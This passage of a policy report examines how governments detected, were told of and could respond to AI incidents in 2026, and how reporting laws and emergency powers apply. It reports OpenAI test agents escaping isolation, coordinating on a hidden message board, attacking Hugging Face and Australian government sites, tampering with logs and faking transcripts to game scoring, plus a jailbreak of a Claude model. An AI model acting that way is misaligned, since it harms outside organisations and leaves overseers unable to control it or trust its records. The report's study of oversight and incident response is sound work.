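Kwon was speaking in Sydney on 6 October, at a hearing of a parliamentary committee on AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

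By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. Its review of past tests goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data.

Kwon said OpenAI had begun to monitor models in real time during training and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Cutting the delay from 84 days to two would be a big improvement, but this is a single case by the company's own account. Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, but only Anthropic holds those records. Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said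 it would welcome.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed and contained an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. The intruder carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement. The company blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

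OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company found that its own agents were responsible. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, when they still had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

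The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. That name alone did not prove much, since intruders often work through other people's machines, as these agents did, so the two companies had to compare their records before either could be confident.

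Luck also played a part. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems and had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the link.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings:

- On about 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
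- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The people in charge of incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant. OpenAI's staff had noticed strange behaviour more than six weeks before the attack but did not recognise it as dangerous. Stopping the tests on 27 June would have halted them two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes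 that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

Stopping the models was slow too. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models responsible for the attack by 23 July. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack to its own agents, it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI was dealing with its own models on systems it controlled, so a government that had to work through the developer could hardly expect to be faster.

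Outsiders have examined part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

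In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents worked for days to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the team examined were fakes. A government investigator trying to establish what an agent did would therefore have to check that the developer's records are genuine.

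OpenAI asked the investigating team to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May, June and early July and OpenAI's response from 19 July, so the public account of both comes mainly from OpenAI. METR, which had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, argued soon after the attack that independent researchers should investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

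### Espionage and other breaches during tests

The earliest case in the table is also the only one in which anyone has publicly accused a government. Anthropic (2025) reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September 2025. The users were trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned their accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

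A private company therefore did work that intelligence services normally do. It could do this because the spies used a model on its servers. If they had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no developer would have been watching. It is unknown whether any government had already noticed the campaign.

In the breaches during tests, the agents were the developers' own. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life, 2026). Meta has also disclosed a breach during a test. These cases suggest that the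 problem is not limited to one company, but they are little guide to how quickly anyone noticed, because a disclosure date is only the latest date by which the developer knew.

OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer. The company had disclosed this by 25 September, when the Associated Press (2026) reported it in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It is unknown whether American agencies had noticed the probing themselves.

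Journalists made at least one incident public. OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI. Without one, each developer decides which incidents to tell governments about and when.

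### What governments noticed for themselves

A government can see more if it runs the agents itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, did this and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Its own staff had set up the test, so the institute did not have to wait for a company's email. It is not known how soon the staff noticed each action. The institute might still not notice an agent misbehaving on a developer's computers, where most such agents run.

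Governments also noticed several deliberate attacks on their own networks. The European Commission detected one on 22 October 2026, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline, a spokesman says in Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, identified the publicly available AI tool the attackers used, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The Commission's highest internal crisis body met in early November. By 19 November the Commission had contained much of the attack, but the spokesman would not say whether it was over or who was behind it.

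Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, spotted suspicious activity on the evening of 25 November, according to *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026). It took many of its online services down the next day without waiting to learn who the attacker was, and they were still offline on 1 December. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham as saying the response followed a "well-rehearsed plan".

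The evidence that AI was involved is weaker. Burnham cited the speed and nature of the activity. He confirmed to members of parliament that AI had enabled the attack, but his office said only that the signs suggested it. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. Speed is weak evidence because ordinary automated hacking tools are also fast. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly warns against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

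On 25 November, Canada discovered a breach of the system through which exporters apply for permits, including permits for military goods. The breach affected about 125,000 documents, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026). The government had detected unauthorised activity on its networks over several weeks and believed that the attackers had AI-enabled tools, but it has not explained the basis for that belief. At the end of September, the country's cyber centre had looked into reports of suspected AI agents on public government websites and found no sign of a compromised government system, according to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*.

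These cases show that states can notice an attack that disrupts their services or takes their files. They also suggest that such attacks are increasing. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) quotes Burnham as saying that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may be due to victims learning to look for AI, and the centre still depends on victims to report attacks.

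### How far states depended on companies

States depended most on companies when an agent exceeded its instructions during training or testing, because the developer held the record of the agent's instructions and actions. The victim could at best detect activity it could not explain. Hugging Face, whose security staff knew AI systems well, detected such activity but could not identify its source. Services Australia did not detect any on its old portal, which mostly served researchers.

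The public cases are probably a biased sample, because intelligence services do not publish what they find. Even in these cases, a security official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. The European Commission kept quiet about the October attack for 28 days and confirmed it only after Politico had reported it. If civilian bodies prefer silence, spy agencies probably keep far more to themselves, and some of what they keep secret may be successes.

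Secret successes cannot explain the Medicare case, though. The Australian Signals Directorate was the Australian agency best placed to find the agent on its own, but the tabled documents show that it learned of the breach from Services Australia on 15 September. It contacted OpenAI the next day to ask for more context.

OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations offer a way to reduce the bias. The company identified the recipients from its own records, so an organisation's wish for publicity or secrecy did not affect whether it was included. A government could ask each recipient whether it had noticed the agent before the notice arrived. The share that said yes would be a fairer measure of detection than press reports, although it would still leave out whatever OpenAI's review had missed.

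The peaceful outcome of these incidents is only weak evidence that states can contain others like them. In the Medicare case, a company from an allied country admitted responsibility and the damage was small. Albanese set up a taskforce and called the breach "obviously unacceptable", but he criticized OpenAI, not the US government. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. No government has publicly named a culprit it could retaliate against for the attacks on the Commission, Britain and Canada.

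Some long delays are more dangerous than others. A government cannot retaliate for a break-in it hasn't noticed, so most of Australia's 84-day delay carried little risk of escalation. The risk is greatest after the victim notices an attack and before anyone can say who was responsible, because officials then have to guess. Australia had no such interval, since it learned of the break-in and the agent responsible from the same email. Hugging Face waited about a week to learn who was responsible, and the European Commission still hadn't named anyone four weeks after it noticed the attack.

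## Do reporting laws bring the right incidents to governments?

Laws in the European Union (EU), California and New York require AI companies to report serious incidents, but most of these duties begin only after an AI system has caused death, injury or serious damage. An incident could turn two states against each other without causing any of these. If an AI agent broke into a foreign ministry's network without damaging anything, its developer would often have no clear duty to tell any government. The laws also leave out much military AI.

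### Who must report what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or migration control and AI inside regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a serious incident to the national product regulator (the market surveillance authority) of the country where it occurred. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and their providers report to the Commission's AI Office. The Act covers providers that market AI in the EU wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

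Article 3(49) of the Act lists four kinds of outcome that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition mostly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The definition is broader about causes. Under draft Commission guidance, described in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an indirect link between the system and the harm is enough.

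For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that don't sign it must show this another way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

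The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page shows that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027, and systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 will therefore have little effect before the end of 2027.

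California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Compromised weights:** someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or bodily injury.
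- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines such a risk as one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce such behaviour don't count.

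A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours for reporting (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The clock starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The Act also sets a 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department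 of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

Zhang and colleagues write that China's regulations also require incident reporting, but the detailed instructions they describe are guidelines. The guidelines sort security incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they cover AI-generated cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues find that China's measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. But Chinese regulators don't always wait for a company's report. In early 2026, they restricted the use of an AI agent called OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security.

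| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; infringed rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | The same; the code also names serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
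| SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| China's guidelines | Ten categories of security incident | Zhang and colleagues give none | Regulators | September 2025, as guidance |

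Many other countries have no reporting law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although two of the ten, France and Germany, are subject to EU law.

A short reporting deadline helps only after a company knows about the incident. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach sooner.

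The information may also go no further than the office that receives it. California's office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that reports under the AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to combine or publish them. None of these laws sends reports directly to the ministers and diplomats who would handle an international crisis.

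### A test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria like those in the laws would catch the incidents that matter. They did not apply the laws themselves. They built their own framework from AI regulation and from reporting rules in other fields, reducing 27 possible considerations to eight criteria:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No exclusion, such as one for military uses, applies.
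3. The incident calls for immediate escalation, because a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody took a model's weights, or the developer lost control.
4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. It caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic).
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
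7. It did permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems or countries share.

An incident escalates, meaning it needs international coordination, if it meets the third criterion or is both severe and cross-border. A less serious incident produces an alert if it still holds a warning for others. The framework discards the rest. The researchers applied these steps to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available, and then changed details to see when the result would change.

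| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Claude | Escalate | Triggered immediate escalation |
| Mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm, but serious potential for abuse |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
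| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Below the threshold, but a warning for others |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems | Discard | Military use, outside the scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn of a future school shooter | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
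| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A linked pattern that crossed borders |
| Planting of Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | A linked pattern that crossed borders |

Five incidents escalated, two produced alerts and three dropped out. The researchers chose the ten cases to cover different risks, and the two Russian cases overlap, so these results do not mean that existing laws would catch half of all serious incidents. Under the researchers' numerical definitions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, so those two escalations depended on their judgement that many smaller harms add up to a severe one.

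The military case matters most for conflict between states. The framework excluded Lavender and Gospel at the second step because it follows the exclusions in existing law. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a model supplied a wrong target during a lawful American strike, its developer would probably not have to report the error to California.

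There are good reasons to keep classified targeting data away from a product regulator. But the exclusion means that knowledge of these failures depends on armed forces reporting on themselves, which these laws do not require.

### Four faults in the legal triggers

Gomez and colleagues argue that four features of current rules cause governments to miss incidents. Their reading of the statutes is broadly right, but it differs from the legal texts in places.

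**Harm must already have occurred.** The AI Act's definition covers an incident only if it "leads to" one of four outcomes, although one of these, infringing somebody's rights, can happen without injury. Gomez and colleagues argue for earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. They correctly identify deception as the only trigger in SB 53 that requires no harm. But they write that stolen weights count if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, which is the wording of the law's whistleblower chapter. The reporting chapter covers theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so the duty to report is even narrower than they suggest. In the EU, by contrast, the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach may require signatories to report some incidents before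 any damage appears.

**Reporting laws treat incidents one at a time.** SB 53 describes catastrophic risk as harm "arising from a single incident". That limit applies only to the triggers that depend on catastrophic risk, but nothing else in the law requires developers to combine related incidents. The AI Act recognises that systemic risks can spread "at scale across the value chain" but does not specify how to detect the pattern. Its Article 73(3) has a separate category of "widespread infringement", which Gomez and colleagues do not mention. This category could cover some harms spread over several countries, but it does not require companies to combine small incidents that have the same cause. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations show why this matters, because each recipient learned about its own incident but could not see how many others there were.

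**Companies cannot test whether some thresholds have been met.** To decide whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to identify every such obligation and work out what a breach would look like in its own data. "Serious harm to a person's health" has no agreed measure either. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but very high. Gomez and colleagues note that a breach causing psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. But these figures apply to catastrophic harm, and a single injury makes an incident reportable if it results from compromised weights or loss of control.

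**Lasting conditions do not fit laws written for single events.** OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a condition has no clear beginning or end, but SB 53 requires an incident's date, and Article 73 requires the report to go to the country where the incident occurred. If the whole condition counted as an incident, it would trigger reports continuously. Gomez and colleagues suggest establishing a normal level and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. The same method could work for AI agents that constantly probe foreign networks, since a sudden rise in attempts would be more informative than any single one. But someone would first have to measure the normal level, and developers hold most of the data.

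### A break-in that damages nothing

Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into the network of an EU country's foreign ministry while doing an unrelated task. It reads some files but damages nothing and hurts nobody. The company discovers this in its logs three days later. The company sells the underlying model in the EU, where the model counts as posing a systemic risk, and has signed the code of practice.

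| Rules | Must the company report? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | The agent is not a high-risk system, and those duties have not begun |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | No listed harm, unless reading the files infringed fundamental rights, for example through personal data |
| Code of practice | Probably, within 5 days | Whether this is a "serious cybersecurity breach" |
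| SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived the company | No death or injury, so only the deception trigger could apply |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53, from 1 January 2027 | The definition is the same |
| China's guidelines | No | The company offers no service in China |

The code is the most likely source of a report, but a company could dispute that its reporting duty applies. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* treats the five-day limit as part of the duty to report serious incidents, and the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed outcomes. The company could therefore argue that a harmless breach does not qualify. If it had been testing an unreleased model, it could also argue that it had not yet placed the model on the EU market.

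California's deception trigger would be just as open to dispute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking ability. The trigger excludes tests "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, and it is unclear whether a hacking test is one. The company would also have to decide whether the behaviour had materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even a report that met the deadline might come too late. In the earlier hypothetical intrusion, the foreign government was ready to retaliate after ten days. A company that noticed the intrusion on day 3 and used all of California's 15 days would report on day 18. Under the code it would report by day 8, two days before the government was ready to retaliate. But that report would go to the AI Office in Brussels, where someone would still have to recognise a diplomatic problem and warn the ministry.

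### Duties that do not wait for harm

Other fields require earlier warnings. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues modelled their third criterion on this list. Their own list includes loss of developer control, so the break-in at the foreign ministry would seem to escalate at once. But they also classify the case of the coding agent that targeted a software maintainer under loss of control, and their framework produced only an alert for it. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but there is no equally clear test for whether a developer has lost control of an agent.

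The health rules also bind governments, so they are designed to carry warnings across borders. Under the AI laws, which bind companies, a warning can stay with the first regulator that receives it. A list of incidents that companies must always report would reduce the risk of escalation only if the government that receives a report also had to tell the affected state.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms in the EU to count related computer failures together. Gomez and colleagues list its thresholds, which include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in at least two member states. If one faulty update causes three failures at a bank, each affecting 40,000 clients, the combined total of 120,000 exceeds the client threshold, although no single failure does. Regulators could apply the same rule to break-ins by the same AI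 model, and numerical thresholds are easier to check than "serious harm".

International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. No binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues, although the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Such a rule might have helped when OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside investigator would have had reason to ask how the agents got access while the damage was still small.

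### Would agencies drown in reports?

Broader reporting duties could make important reports harder to find among trivial ones. Sidhu and colleagues note that such duties may also increase the burden on companies and agencies, particularly if officials have to read each report themselves. Companies already struggle with the number of alerts from their own monitoring tools. A company that fears a penalty might also report everything, leaving the regulator to work out what matters.

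Supporters of broad reporting reply that some dangers are visible only across many minor cases, which a narrow reporting duty would not collect. Automatic detection alone would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

The objection is strong against a duty to report every malfunction but much weaker against a duty to report a short list of dangerous events, such as stolen weights or an agent's unauthorised entry into a government network. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations covered about eleven months of records. If each notice had been a separate report to a regulator, the regulator would have received about two a week. A small team could handle that number today, though it could grow quickly as companies run more agents. The first report on each incident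 could be brief, since SB 53 already asks for only a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

Those reports would need their own route to officials who can act on them, or they could sit unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did.

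## Who in a government can act, and what can they stop?

In the United States, the United Kingdom and China, several offices would share the response to an AI emergency, and their strongest powers come from laws written for other purposes, such as export control and disaster relief. The clearest public test of such a power came in June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide within hours. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company, controlled access to the models and chose to comply. It could not have stopped a foreign company's agent on a foreign server, or recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

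### Who leads in each country

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures and recommend better responses. Its report on the risks of AI and the government's role is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The administration does not present the group as a regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Clayton can reach the president quickly, but his office gives him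 no power to halt a company's model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which does much of the practical work, can order civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect software, but it mostly advises private companies. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that by 30 November CISA had responded to numerous attacks in which AI tools automated parts of the hacking, though the agency gave no count. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force does not include CISA, and that experts think this could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA has given its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address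 cyber, infrastructure threats*). That guidance could speed up decisions in a crisis, provided the officials making them are talking to CISA.

The government's main experts on AI models work in the Commerce Department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center tests models that companies share with it, but it cannot order a company to take one offline. On 16 October, its parent institute, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including drills, outside auditors and ways to terminate an agent quickly.

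National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that, under the definition accompanying the ten practices, a "control incident" requires an agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed. If a foreign spy hijacks the agent with planted text, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. Responders therefore need to know whether an outsider was involved before they can classify the incident, and that may be the hardest thing to find out.

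In Britain, one ministry usually leads in an emergency and the Cabinet Office coordinates the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, can explain what a model can do, but no statute lets it compel a company to stop one. Ministers have a much broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security and existing law is not enough. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly ministers could apply it to a data centre.

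British planning may also overlook the AI emergencies that would be hardest to improvise a response to. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the current rules may differ. Under a two-year limit, a danger that experts expect in three years would be left out, even if preparing for it took four. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI failure well enough to say whether it meets the likelihood threshold. The government's risk register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up gradually, whereas an emergency plan has to be built around a sudden event. Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for working out which capabilities would be needed across departments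 in an AI crisis.

China has gone further on paper, with a National Emergency Response Plan that calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery, and a national standards committee's guidelines on generative AI follow the same phases. Regulators also have power over developers before a crisis, since providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment.

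Zhang and colleagues nevertheless judge that China's mechanisms for preventing an AI catastrophe are still underdeveloped and that much technical work remains. Their study is mostly about prevention, so it offers little evidence of how well the authorities could contain a runaway system. But China has shown that it can isolate a region. The authorities cut most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after riots there in July 2009.

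| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would lead | The White House; the Super Intelligence Force coordinates | A lead ministry with the Cabinet Office; none named for planning across departments | The central government, with its internet regulator |
| Who has the expertise | CAISI, CISA, the intelligence agencies | AI Security Institute, National Cyber Security Centre | The national computer emergency team and standards committee |
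| A power it could use | Export controls, as in June 2026 | Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act | Control over public AI services and networks |
| Plan | Voluntary practices for companies; CISA's internal guidance | General emergency plans; AI treated as a chronic risk | A national plan that names AI, with guidelines for companies |

### What studies of preparedness found

*AI emergency preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, examined whether US federal agencies could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. It found gaps and urged the government to close them. The study predates today's agencies and rules, so its assessment is out of date, but its scenarios are still relevant. Within about two years, OpenAI's agents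 had broken out of a test, and a bypass of a model's safeguards had prompted a federal order, although both cases were far less severe than the study's scenarios.

In 2025, RAND researchers studied loss of control over AI. The study by Somani and colleagues found no agreed trigger for an emergency response. RAND researchers also outlined a response plan and examined drastic technical options, including shutting down the internet, using specialised AI to hunt a rogue system, and disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear burst.

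Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, turns this into a framework for the response itself. It separates accidental loss of control, in which systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. An accident calls for automatic circuit breakers that responders can reset quickly. An adversarial system calls for deliberate steps that stay in force until investigators are sure the threat has gone. Both kinds of response come in three classes:

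- Class 0 measures affect no more than one facility, such as a data centre.
- Class 1 measures restrict wider infrastructure, for example by closing a cloud region or part of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, at a probable cost to billions of people.

The distinction between accidents and adversaries is sensible, but a government may not know which it faces when it has to choose a response. The framework is also purely conceptual and leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, which determine whether containment calms a dispute between states. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection works badly. That may be true of a catastrophe everyone can see, but an AI agent reading files in a foreign ministry won't trigger a response until someone notices it.

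### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report and acted on 12 June.

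| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5.21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| Late 12 June | Anthropic cuts off every user of both models | 0 |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 |

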